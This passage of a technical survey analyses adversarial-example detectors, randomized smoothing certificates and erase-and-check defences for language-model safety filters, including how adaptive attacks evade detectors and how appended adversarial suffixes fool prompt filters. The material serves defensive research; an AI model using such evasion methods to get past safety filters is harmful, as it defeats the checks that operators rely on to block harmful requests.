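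One version of the detector needs only clean examples. It attacks 1,000 of them, fits a normal distribution to the step counts (after a transformation if necessary) and flags any input whose count is more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. If clean inputs take 100 steps on average with a standard deviation of 30, the threshold is about 62 steps. The threshold is chosen so that about 10% of clean inputs are flagged.

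The other version also needs adversarial examples. It compares the new input's step count with those of 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial examples, finds the 100 nearest, and flags the input if most of them are adversarial. This can detect more complicated patterns, but the defender has to guess which attacks to include.

Both versions can combine all four attacks. The nearest-neighbour detector compares lists of four counts, while the clean-only detector in the journal version flags an input if at least two of the four attacks succeed on it suspiciously easily.

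### Detection rates and false alarms

These are the journal version's results for the combined detectors. The attackers did not know about the detector.

| Data and detector | FGSM caught | JSMA caught | DeepFool caught | C&W caught | Clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nearest neighbours | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 1.9% |
| MNIST, clean-only | 99.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 95.7% | 5.2% |
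| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours | 82.9% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 89.9% | 7.6% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-only | 70.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 78.9% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet, nearest neighbours | 90.0% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 94.4% | 10.8% |
| ImageNet, clean-only | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% | 96.4% | 11.8% |

The nearest-neighbour detector had some advantage because its stored examples came from the same kinds of attack as the test examples. The clean-only detector did not have this advantage but still did better on ImageNet, though with slightly more false alarms.

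These ImageNet rates are close to those that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured for A²D in their 2026 comparison.

A defender can reduce false alarms by requiring more of the attacks to mark an input as suspicious before flagging it. On MNIST, flagging an input when any one of the four attacks marks it catches 99.9% of adversarial examples but also flags 25.2% of clean digits. Requiring all four removes the false alarms but catches only 72.9% of adversarial examples.

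### Running time

For the detectors that use a single attack, the journal version gives the average number of steps and the time per step. The last column shows the product of the two, which is the time for a clean image.

| Data and attack | Steps, adversarial | Steps, clean | Threshold | Attacks caught | Clean flagged | Time, clean image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, BIM | 16 | 148 | 122 | 99.8% | up to 10.3% | 0.31 s |
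| CIFAR-10, BIM | 14 | 65 | 35 | 93.0% | up to 26.0% | 1.0 s |
| CIFAR-10, DBA | 252 | 744 | 409 | 87.7% | up to 26.0% | 32 s |
| ImageNet, BIM | 1 | 4 | 2 | 95.2% | 10.4% | 0.07 s |
| ImageNet, JSMA | 6 | 67 | 11 | 95.4% | 11.4% | 1.6 s |
| ImageNet, DBA | 143 | 451 | 219 | 93.9% | 12.0% | 44 s |

The false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 is high because Zhao and colleagues set the threshold to match an older detector for comparison. The older detector looks for labels that change when the network is slightly altered. It flagged 26% of clean photographs and caught 90.6% of attacks, and by the same calculation it took about 30 seconds per clean image.

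Clean images take the longest to check, and they make up the great majority of inputs in most systems. Zhao and colleagues suggest stopping the attack once it reaches the threshold, because the detector is then certain to accept the input. This changes no decisions and limits BIM to about 0.56 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 seconds on ImageNet.

The combined detectors are much slower because they include DBA. With a limit of 219 steps, DBA alone would take about 21 seconds on a clean ImageNet image. A live system would probably have to leave DBA out, and the accuracy in the earlier table would no longer apply.

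### Steps are a poor measure of distance

If BIM changes each input value by at most α per step and crosses the boundary after k steps, it ends at most kα from the input under the L∞ norm, so the boundary is at most kα away. Counter-Attack measures the distance to the point its attacks find, which gives a bound at least as tight from the same computation.

The difference between step count and measured distance matters when the attack does not move in a straight line. Suppose α is 0.01 and two inputs each take ten steps. The first attack keeps changing every value in the same direction and ends 0.10 away. The second moves every value seven steps one way and three steps back, and ends 0.04 away. If ε is 0.05, the measured distance proves that the second input is non-robust. The step count, which is ten for both, proves only that each input is within 0.10 of a boundary.

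A step count also can't be interpreted without the attack's settings. BIM's threshold is 122 on MNIST, 35 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet, and none of these numbers can be compared with an ε. Step counts can be too coarse because they are whole numbers. On ImageNet, the detector has to separate averages of one and four steps, so moving the threshold by one step could change the false-alarm rate considerably. Smaller steps would give finer counts but take longer.

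Because A²D doesn't use ε, it can still separate clean photographs from attacks if the attacks lie closer to the boundary, even where an exact check would flag nearly every clean photograph. But it loses the exact check's guarantee, since an attack well within ε of the boundary passes if attacking it again takes about as many steps as attacking a clean image.

### When the signal fails

A²D works best against attacks that stop just past the boundary, so, like Liu and colleagues' certified radii, it is weak against FGSM. On a CIFAR-10 network that classified 80.3% of test images correctly, BIM's step count separated C&W examples from clean images with an AUROC of 0.998, but the AUROC for FGSM examples was only 0.712. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the network's low accuracy, which makes clean images easy to attack as well. The CLEVER scores suggest that FGSM examples also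 lie unusually far past the boundary, since their average score is 0.27, compared with 0.39 for clean images. On a network with 90.5% accuracy, the AUROC for FGSM rose to 0.90.

Clean inputs near the decision boundary cause false alarms even when the attack measures their robustness well. An attack may need only a few steps to change the model's prediction for an unusual digit or an ambiguous photograph, as with an adversarial example.

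Misleading gradients can cause the detector to miss non-robust inputs. BIM uses only the gradient's sign, so it takes full-size steps even when the gradient is tiny. But if the gradient is exactly zero, as on the flat parts of Goodfellow's staircase, the attack never moves. The count then reaches its limit, and the detector treats the input as very robust. DBA avoids this problem because it uses no gradients, but it is the slowest of the four attacks and usually the least accurate.

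Some manipulated inputs are more robust than clean ones. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that a small pattern in the image, called a trigger, always produces a chosen label. The trigger has to work on many different images, so its effect is hard to undo. Zhao and colleagues measured an average CLEVER score of 0.020 for digits with a trigger and 0.0098 for clean ones, so a detector that flags low step counts would pass the triggered digits. For these inputs, Zhao and colleagues instead run two attack steps and flag the input if the largest value in a chosen hidden layer is still unusually high.

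### The authors' adaptive tests

An attacker who knows about A²D needs an adversarial example that takes many steps to change back. Zhao and colleagues consider adding the step count to the attack's objective but dismiss this as infeasible, because the count has no gradient and computing it means running another attack at every step.

They test a simpler approach using the C&W attack's confidence setting, κ, which controls how far the wrong label's score must exceed every other label's. A larger κ pushes the example further past the decision boundary.

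| κ | MNIST: steps to change back | MNIST: L2 size of attack | CIFAR-10: steps to change back | CIFAR-10: L2 size of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.4 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 20.3 | 2.11 | 17.3 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 42.6 | 2.53 | 34.4 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10, raising κ from 0 to 8 makes the attack 2.4 times as large but multiplies the step count by 25. The count of 34.4 is just below the threshold of 35 in the running-time table, although that threshold is for a different network. An L2 change of 0.99, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by only about 4.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these figures don't support the argument by Zhao and colleagues that evading A²D introduces large distortions. They report no detection rates for A²D against this attack on such a network, or on ImageNet.

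On MNIST, A²D caught every example up to κ = 15 and missed about 3% at κ = 20, where the test ended. If the counts in the table kept rising at the same rate, the average would reach the earlier MNIST threshold of 122 at about κ = 23. The attack's L2 size would then be about 4.1, less than half the 8.4 that the test allowed. That threshold also comes from a different digit network, but the test may well have stopped just before A²D began to fail.

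In the MNIST test, Zhao and colleagues combined A²D with an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs each image, and flagged images that differed too much from their reconstructions. The autoencoder missed 21% of attacks at κ = 0 and none at κ = 20, so the two detectors together caught every attack. But the attack wasn't designed to fool the autoencoder. That detector comes from a defence called MagNet, which Carlini and Wagner had already criticised in a 2017 paper whose title calls it "not robust to adversarial examples".

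They also suggest running A²D on an adversarially trained network, where an attack needs a larger change to cross the boundary. If the size of the change is limited, the attacker can then move only a little past the boundary. On such a network trained on CIFAR-10, with L2 changes of up to 1.6, the attack succeeded on 72% of images at κ = 0, 21% at κ = 10 and none at κ = 15 or above. With A²D added, it succeeded on none at κ = 0 and on at most 3% at any setting.

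The abstract's claim that success "drops to 0%" therefore describes the easiest setting for A²D. The result is still good, and the combination makes sense because each defence is strongest where the other is weak. But Zhao and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for A²D on this network, so the trade-off between detection and false alarms is unknown. They also tested only the BIM detector against the adaptive attack, not the combined detector, which they expect to be harder to evade.

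### A detector that flags too many steps

Yu, Hu and colleagues had already used step counts in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019), but with the opposite rule. Their detector flags an input if changing its label takes too many steps. It also adds random noise to the input and flags it if the network's output probabilities change too much.

They argue that clean photographs are stable under random noise but easy to attack deliberately, because few directions lead to the boundary but the distance along those directions is short. An ordinary adversarial example lies just past the boundary, so noise easily disturbs it. An attacker can avoid this by moving further in, but the resulting image then takes more steps to attack, so meeting one condition makes the other harder to meet.

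The two detectors disagree partly because they count steps towards different labels. A²D mostly uses attacks that can change the label to any other, and for an adversarial example the nearest alternative is often the original label. Yu and colleagues also count steps towards a randomly chosen label, which may be no closer to an adversarial example than to a clean image. In the 2021 CLEVER measurements on MNIST, clean digits scored about 75 times as high as adversarial ones when the target could be any other label, but only about 20 times as high when it was the least likely label.

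The table gives the lowest detection rate among the main attacks that Yu and colleagues tested in each setting.

| Attacker and data | L∞ limit | Caught with 10% of clean images flagged | Caught with 20% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector, ImageNet | 0.03 | 98.9% | not given |
| Unaware of the detector, ImageNet | 0.1 | 67.8% | not given |
| Aware of the detector, ImageNet | 0.1 | 26.4% | 49.0% |
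| Aware of the detector, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 18.7% | 37.4% |

Flagging images at random would catch 10% of attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate and 20% at a 20% rate. The detector did better than that against informed attackers, while Feature Squeezing, an older detector, caught almost none of their ImageNet attacks. The attackers also had a generous L∞ limit of 0.1, which allows changes that people can often see. Even so, the detector missed nearly three quarters of the strongest ImageNet attacks at the 10% false-alarm rate.

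The full check took about five seconds per clean image, mostly spent counting steps towards any other label. On CIFAR-10, that count detected none of the informed attacks. The network's probabilities for clean images were so close to 0 or 1 that the inner attack needed far too many steps. This problem, which would make A²D miss attacks, makes this detector flag clean images unless the defender sets the threshold so high that the count is useless.

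Yu and colleagues did not claim that their detector was impossible to evade. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented it and twelve other published defences, even though the original researchers had tried to test these defences against adaptive attacks. A defender should therefore not expect the detection rates in the table against a stronger attacker. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences, and concluded that evaluators have to tailor the attack to each one.

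Zhao and colleagues' adaptive test of A²D falls short of this standard because it only changes one setting of an existing attack. Their reason for not going further, that A²D's step count has no gradient, is also weak. Yu and colleagues' detector also uses a step count with no gradient, and they attacked it by optimising a smooth substitute for the count.

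## Randomized smoothing with fewer samples

Linear relaxations do not scale to large networks, and ordinary networks have no useful Lipschitz bound. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by replacing the classifier with a vote over its predictions on many noisy copies of the input, then certifying the result. This works with any network but takes thousands of forward passes per input, so researchers have looked for ways to use fewer.

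In this section, a miss is an input that the check certifies even though the voting classifier is not robust there. A false alarm is an input that the check does not certify even though the voting classifier is robust there.

### Certifying a majority vote

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard certificate. Let f be the original network. The smoothed classifier g adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and returns the label that f is most likely to give. If that label has a probability p above ½, g returns the same label everywhere within an L2 distance of

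r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 the radius is 0.58.

The proof uses the network that is easiest to attack among all those that give the label a probability of p at x. That network has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the attacker's direction. Moving the input by r lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above ½ when r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). This radius is exact for a linear network, but the true radius can be larger for other networks, so the check can flag robust inputs even with unlimited samples.

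Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify n new copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that holds with confidence 1 − α, using the Clopper–Pearson method for yes-or-no counts.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the label and the radius it implies. Otherwise, abstain.

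Using new copies in step 2 avoids a bias, because chance tends to inflate the winning class's share of a small vote. A check with a fixed ε flags the input if the procedure abstains or returns a radius below ε.

With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, one graphics card took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still gives tens or hundreds of thousands of copies as typical. The computation does bring higher certified accuracy. At an L2 radius of 1, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 37% of ImageNet images, compared with 22.4% for the 2026 LipNeXt network, which needs only one forward pass.

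### What fewer samples cost

The number of copies, n, limits the radius even when every copy gets the same label. If p were below α^(1/n), the chance of all n copies getting that label would be less than α, so the lower bound on p in this case is α^(1/n). The table uses α = 0.001 and scales its times from the 110 seconds that 100,000 copies take.

| Copies | Lower bound on p | Largest radius | Time per ImageNet photograph |
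|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.1 s |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.1 s |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 11 s |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 110 s |

With fewer than ten copies, the bound is below ½ and the procedure always abstains. At the other end, a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes. (Cohen and colleagues say about 100,000, which is right only as an order of magnitude.)

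When the vote is not unanimous, as is usually the case, a small sample causes false alarms at smaller radii too. Suppose σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, so the lower bound on p has to reach 97.7%. With 100 copies, the check flags every input. With 1,000 copies, it passes an input only if at most nine votes go to other labels. With 100,000 copies, it allows about 2,130 such votes, or 2.1%. An input with a true p of 98.5% has a radius of 0.54 and should pass, but the check flags it about 93% of the time with 1,000 copies and almost never with 100,000.

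Putting the raw vote share into the formula without the confidence bound replaces the false alarms with misses. For example, an input 0.47 from the boundary of a linear network is non-robust for ε = 0.5 and has a p of 97%. With 100 copies, the check wrongly certifies this input in 42% of runs, because the raw share is at least 98%. In about 5% of runs, the vote is unanimous and the formula gives an infinite radius. With the confidence bound, the check would wrongly certify the input in at most 0.1% of runs, however few copies it used.

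Predicting the smoothed label without certifying a radius takes much less computation. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per prediction with 100 noisy copies, and the procedure abstained on 12% of images. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. These rates are for clean images. An attacker can force many more abstentions by perturbing inputs so that two labels get nearly equal shares of the vote.

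### Spending samples where they help

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, report that 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly reduce the radius by only about 20%. They explain this with an approximation for the radius to expect from n copies:

r ≈ σ·Φ⁻¹(p − z·√(p(1 − p)/n)),

where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. If p is 0.95, the radius with unlimited copies is 1.64σ. The formula gives 1.62σ for 100,000 copies and 1.47σ for 1,000, a loss of about 10% for a hundredth of the work.

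The approximation is unreliable when p is close to 1 and n is small. For p = 0.99 and 100 copies, it gives a radius of 1.74σ, although even a unanimous vote certifies only 1.50σ. It can help a defender decide whether to draw more samples, as Seferis and colleagues propose, but computing the certificate itself requires the exact bound.

The loss depends on p, so the number of copies can vary with the input. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) first classifies 1,000 copies to get a rough range for p. It then uses a precomputed table to find the smallest sample that should keep the radius within 0.05 of what 100,000 copies would certify. On ImageNet with σ = 1, this method used 26,000 copies per image on average and cut the time for 500 images from 962 minutes to 250. Using 26,000 copies for every image took equally long but reduced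 the radius of at least one image by 0.35.

That is still 30 seconds per image, and the average radius is the wrong target for a live check, which only compares the radius with a single threshold. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the method certified the correct label for 49.4% of images at a radius of 0.5. Giving every image the same number of copies, about 22,000, certified 52.0%. The method uses fewer copies on inputs with moderate p, which are often near the threshold, where losing 0.05 of radius is enough to cause a false alarm.

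A fixed-ε check would do better to keep sampling until the answer is clear. It cannot recompute the ordinary bound after every vote and stop at the first good result, because each look adds another chance of error. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voracek, 2024) instead uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size at once. As printed, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues uses the first 1,000 votes to choose the sample size and then counts them again in the final bound, so the stated confidence is not exact. The effect is probably small when those votes are a small part of the total.

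*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of two such methods on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 10,000 copies and strict settings. The one based on Seferis and colleagues' work used 5,883 copies on average (41% below the limit), and the one inspired by Voracek used 7,281 (27% below). These savings are useful for evaluating a network, but each input still needs thousands of passes.

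*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reuses earlier results when a certified network changes slightly. This can be sound because an input's label loses at most as much probability as the fraction of noisy copies on which the old and new networks disagree. If the label's probability was at least 0.99 under the old network and the networks disagree on at most 0.2% of noisy copies, its probability under the new network is at least 0.988, and the certified radius falls only from 2.33σ to 2.26σ. The method needs earlier results for the same input, so it helps recertify a test set after an update but does little for new inputs to a live system.

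### Predicting the vote in one pass

A network can also learn to predict the vote. Accelerated Smoothing, a 2024 method, trained one on precomputed vote counts, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) points out that the resulting radii had no formal guarantee. If the predicted share is too high, the radius is too large, as also happens when a raw vote share is too high.

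Park and colleagues add a correction for this. Their method, RRISE, starts from a copy of the original network and trains its last part to predict, from the clean image, what share of 10,000 noisy copies of that image would be assigned to each class. They then compare the predicted shares with sampled ones on a calibration set and choose a number δ to subtract from every predicted share. The certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(predicted share − δ), and computing it takes one forward pass.

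The table gives the share of test images with the correct label and any certified radius above zero.

| Data | 10,000 noisy copies | RRISE, one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.8% | 33.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 28.0% | 27.4% |

RRISE also did much better than the 2024 method on the two harder datasets, even after Park and colleagues gave the 2024 method the same correction. On CIFAR-100, the 2024 method certified only 17.8%. Preparing RRISE's training data takes a lot of computation, so RRISE uses less in total than full sampling only after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs.

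The close agreement in the table is weaker evidence about a live check than it seems, because the table counts an image however small its radius is. The main comparison also uses a confidence of only 75% for both methods, whereas Cohen and colleagues used 99.9%. For RRISE, the predicted share minus δ can therefore be too high for up to a quarter of all inputs. If RRISE certified half of all inputs, up to half of its certificates could overstate the radius without violating the guarantee.

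A more serious problem is that the guarantee, like the one for margin thresholds set from a calibration sample, does not cover inputs that an attacker chooses. The predictor is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker could search for an input on which it predicts a large majority that the real vote would not produce. Sampling the vote avoids this weakness because its confidence bound holds for any input.

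Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) designed ProxC, the one-pass check in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, with manipulated inputs in mind. ProxC adds noise to the input once, runs the network and approves the input if its confidence is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they run full smoothing on 200 to 500 unlabelled clean images and choose a value that limits how often ProxC approves an image that smoothing did not certify.

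The noise makes the guarantee carry over to attacked inputs. By the same argument as in the smoothing theorem, an attack of size r can raise the chance of approval only by a known amount. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, it can raise a rate of 2.7% to at most 5%. To keep wrong approvals below 5% under attack, the defender therefore calibrates the check to 2.7% on clean images. The allowance shrinks quickly as the radius grows. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

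| L2 radius | Calibration limit, calculated | Certified by full smoothing | Approved by ProxC | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | 45.5% | none | – |

The result in the last row comes from the small calibration set. The calibration rule always adds one imaginary error as a precaution. With 500 images, that error alone is 0.2%, which exceeds the 0.08% limit, so no threshold qualifies. The rule needs at least about 1,200 images. A variant that samples heavily during calibration did reach this radius on a vision transformer, approving 38.9% of images, while full smoothing certified 59.8%.

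The guarantee is an average over all inputs, of which at most 5% should be both successfully attacked and approved. Full smoothing certifies 70% of images at the smallest radius, so at most 30% can be attacked successfully. If the check wrongly approved 5% of all inputs, it would therefore miss at least one in six successful attacks. The rate of wrong approvals can also be higher for particular classes, and an attacker who can choose which images to manipulate would pick those. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold for each input and recommend the check for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets.

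The saving depends on how the system handles inputs that the quick check rejects. The quick check cuts certification from 1,950 passes to one, but finding the smoothed label still takes 50, so the total falls from 2,000 passes to 51. If the system then runs full smoothing on every rejected input, it needs 829 passes on average. This recovers the approvals lost by the quick check but doesn't correct its wrong approvals.

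### Average-case robustness

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han et al., 2023) measures the probability that random noise leaves the network's label unchanged, rather than the distance to an attack. It calls this probability average-case robustness and derives analytical formulas to estimate it, which replace most or all of the sampling.

One such formula applies when the network is linear near x. If the predicted label's score exceeds the only other label's score by m, and this margin changes by at most s per unit of distance, the probability that the noise leaves the prediction unchanged is Φ(m/(σs)). One forward pass gives m and one backward pass gives s. The formula becomes inaccurate when the network is nonlinear within the range of the noise.

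Even a perfect estimate would not rule out an attack. For example, suppose a linear network has 3,072 input values and an input lies 0.4 from the boundary. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.5, nearly fourteen times that distance, but it spreads over 3,072 directions and only one leads straight across the boundary. The noise changes the label about once in 31,600 tries, while a deliberate change of slightly more than 0.4 in that direction always changes it.

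For noise confined to a ball around the input, adversarial robustness depends on whether the prediction stays the same with probability exactly 1, ignoring regions with zero volume. A sample or an approximate formula cannot distinguish 1 from 0.99999. Average-case robustness is a reasonable measure for sensor noise, but defenders cannot use it to rule out nearby adversarial examples.

### Certifying one classifier and running another

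Cohen and colleagues also derive their certificate from how rarely noise changes the label. Their certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not the original network f, so it does not contradict the last example. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes smoothing as recasting the model as a smoothed classifier, "which in turn is certified".

Suppose f gives the wrong label in a tiny region 0.01 away from x, and one noisy copy of x in a million lands there. With σ = 0.25, a vote of 100,000 copies is unanimous about 90% of the time, and a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 0.95. The certificate is correct for g because the region is too small to change the majority label. But an attacker who moves the input into the region changes f's label, so the attack succeeds if the system uses the certificate to approve the input and then returns f's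 label instead of the majority label.

Zhang and colleagues used smoothing in this mismatched way as a baseline for their margin detectors. The attacks targeted an ordinary VGG16. The baseline computed the smoothed classifier's certified radius with σ = 0.25 and 512 noisy copies of each input, and flagged the input if the radius was below ε.

| L2 radius, CIFAR-10 | Attacks caught | Clean images flagged |
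|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38.5% | 46.0% |
| 0.1 | 53.0% | 60.2% |
| 0.3 | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

At a radius of 0.05, the baseline flagged clean images more often than attacked ones, so flagging at random would have worked better. By the symmetry argument, if an attacked image passes the check, g gives it the same label as the original. The 61.5% of attacks that passed therefore changed f's label but, apart from rare sampling errors, not g's. This means the result doesn't show that smoothing fails against these attacks.

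The choice of σ and the number of copies also put the baseline at a disadvantage at larger radii. If α was 0.001, 512 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 0.55. The check therefore had to flag every ImageNet input at ε = 1, and it did. The baseline did better on handwritten digits at ε = 0.5, where it caught every attack and flagged 22% of clean digits. The same table lists 98% of clean digits as flagged at ε = 1 and ε = 2, but the figure should be 100%, because no digit could have had a certified radius that large. The program may have let abstentions pass.

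Zhang and colleagues also tested a stricter version that compares the labels of f and g. At a radius of 0.05, it caught 93.5% of attacks and flagged 93.2% of clean images. They describe the rule as flagging an input only if the labels differ and the radius is below ε. But that rule could not flag more clean images than the radius test alone, which flagged 46.0%, so their program presumably flagged an input if either condition held.

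That either-or rule can protect f. Suppose f and g agree on a clean image x, and an attack of size up to ε changes f's label. If g's certified radius at the attacked image is at least ε, g gives that image the same label as x, so f and g now disagree and the rule flags the image. If the radius is smaller than ε, the rule flags the image for that reason. Apart from sampling errors, the rule can miss such attacks only when f and g already disagreed on the clean image.

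On this VGG16, f and g often disagreed. If the either-or reading is right, 47% of clean images had a sufficient certified radius but were labelled differently by f and g. Cohen and colleagues train the original network on noisy images because a network that has only seen clean ones may not recognise noisy copies. Its smoothed version can then be very stable and still give the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues found that training on noisy images increased the baseline's detection rate, but the baseline still flagged many more clean images than their own detectors did.

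## Checking language-model prompts: erase-and-check and its faster variants

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can sometimes get an answer by adding text to the request. Many operators therefore put a safety filter, a classifier that labels each prompt harmful or safe, in front of the model. Added text can fool the filter too. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) trained a small filter that recognised every harmful prompt in their test set. After an automated search added 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to each prompt, the filter recognised none.

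Erase-and-check runs the filter on the prompt and on many versions of it with some tokens erased. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these texts harmful. In this section, a miss is a harmful prompt that the check passes, and a false alarm is a harmless prompt that it rejects.

### Why one erased version is the original prompt

Let P be a harmful prompt that the filter recognises, and suppose an attacker appends a suffix α of at most d tokens. The check runs the filter on P + α, then on versions with the last token erased, the last two erased, and so on up to the last d. One of these versions has exactly α erased, which leaves P. The filter labels P harmful, so the check rejects the prompt.

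The proof doesn't depend on what the suffix contains or how the attacker found it, and it also works for other kinds of addition. If the attacker may insert one block of text anywhere, the check erases each block of up to d tokens in turn. If the attacker may scatter single tokens through the prompt, the check erases each set of up to d tokens in turn. In each case, one of the resulting versions is the original prompt, without the attacker's additions.

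The guarantee for images relied on distance being symmetric. Adding text is not symmetric, so the check has to delete text to undo an addition. Zargarbashi and colleagues use the term "inverse ball" for the set of inputs that the reverse operation can reach.

The guarantee applies only to the label "harmful". Kumar and colleagues argue that users have little reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful, so a prompt can be rejected if even one of its erased versions is labeled harmful. A majority vote over the same versions, as in randomized smoothing, could guarantee detection only for suffixes of up to d/2 tokens.

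### What the guarantee inherits from the filter

If the filter does not flag P on its own, the guarantee doesn't apply to P. The guaranteed detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on plain harmful prompts, which can be measured without any attacks. Kumar and colleagues built one filter by instructing Llama 2, a general language model, to classify prompts. It flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. Their other filter, DistilBERT, is a much smaller network that they trained for the task, and it flagged all 120 harmful requests in its test set. By the calculation used earlier for margin thresholds, that result shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 2.5%, but only for prompts like those in AdvBench.

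Filters can do worse on other prompts. *DecipherGuard* (2025) tested four filters on 1,879 unsafe prompts with no attack added, and the best two caught 81.64% and 76.64%. An erase-and-check system built on the best filter would have no guarantee for the prompts that filter missed, about 18% of the total.

The guarantee also covers only the stated kind of addition. If an attacker rewords the request, translates it or adds more than d tokens, the filter may not recognise any of the erased versions. The suffix version of the check does not cover text placed before the request.

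### The number of versions

Covering more kinds of addition quickly becomes expensive. These are the numbers of texts the filter has to examine when the received prompt has 50 tokens:

| Additions covered | Texts to examine |
|---|---|
| A suffix of up to 20 tokens | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 811 |
| Up to 3 tokens, anywhere | 20,876 |
| Up to 20 tokens, anywhere | about 10¹⁴ |

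The third number is the sum of one unaltered prompt, 50 versions with one token erased, 1,225 with two erased and 19,600 with three erased.

Using the DistilBERT filter on a data-centre graphics card, Kumar and colleagues took 0.30 seconds per prompt to check for a single inserted block of up to 30 tokens. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for up to two, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six. Their harmless prompts average about 14 tokens, so a prompt of 50 tokens would take far longer. Llama 2 was up to 20 times slower than DistilBERT when checking for suffixes and up to 40 times slower for inserted blocks.

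Each additional version also raises the chance that the filter will reject a harmless prompt. If it wrongly flagged each version with an independent probability of 1%, checking 21 texts would reject 19% of harmless prompts. With 20,876 texts, even an error rate of 0.01% would reject 88%. In practice, the errors overlap because the versions are so similar, and the measured false-alarm rates were low, at about 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT for suffixes. Kumar and colleagues reduced these errors by training DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts and by instructing Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a text was unclear or incomplete.

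But the harmless prompts were easy. ChatGPT wrote them about topics such as solar energy or the life of Marie Curie. "How do I make a bomb disposal robot?" is harder, because erasing the end leaves "How do I make a bomb", which a good filter should flag. Any check with the suffix guarantee has to reject the full question, because it is a recognisable harmful request followed by a few extra tokens. An exact robustness check likewise has to flag clean images near the decision boundary.

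The survey *SoK* (2026) tested defences for Llama-3.1-8B on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions worded like harmful ones. The refusal rate on the harmless questions was 8.0% without a defence and 46.8% with erase-and-check.

### Three faster searches

Kumar and colleagues also propose three faster variants that search for a harmful version of the prompt without checking every version. Like heuristic attacks, these searches can miss a harmful version, so all three variants lose the guarantee. If a search does find one, a full check covering the same erasures would also reject the prompt.

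The table gives their results with the DistilBERT filter, against suffixes of up to 20 tokens.

| Variant | Setting | Attacked prompts caught | Harmless prompts rejected | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandEC (random) | 30% of erased versions | over 90% | at most about 2% | under 0.03 s |
| GreedyEC (greedy) | nine deletions | over 94% | under 4% | under 0.06 s |
| GradEC (gradient) | 100 steps | 76% | not reported | under 0.4 s |

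RandEC examines the received prompt and a random sample of the erased versions. It can't reject more harmless prompts than the full check, because it examines a subset of the same texts. If only one of N erased versions triggers the filter, a random sample of k versions includes it with probability k/N. The chance of catching the attack therefore equals the fraction sampled, which is 30% for six versions out of 20. The chance rises quickly if more versions trigger the filter:

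| Versions that trigger the filter, out of 20 | Chance that a sample of six catches the attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 79% |
| 6 | 92% |

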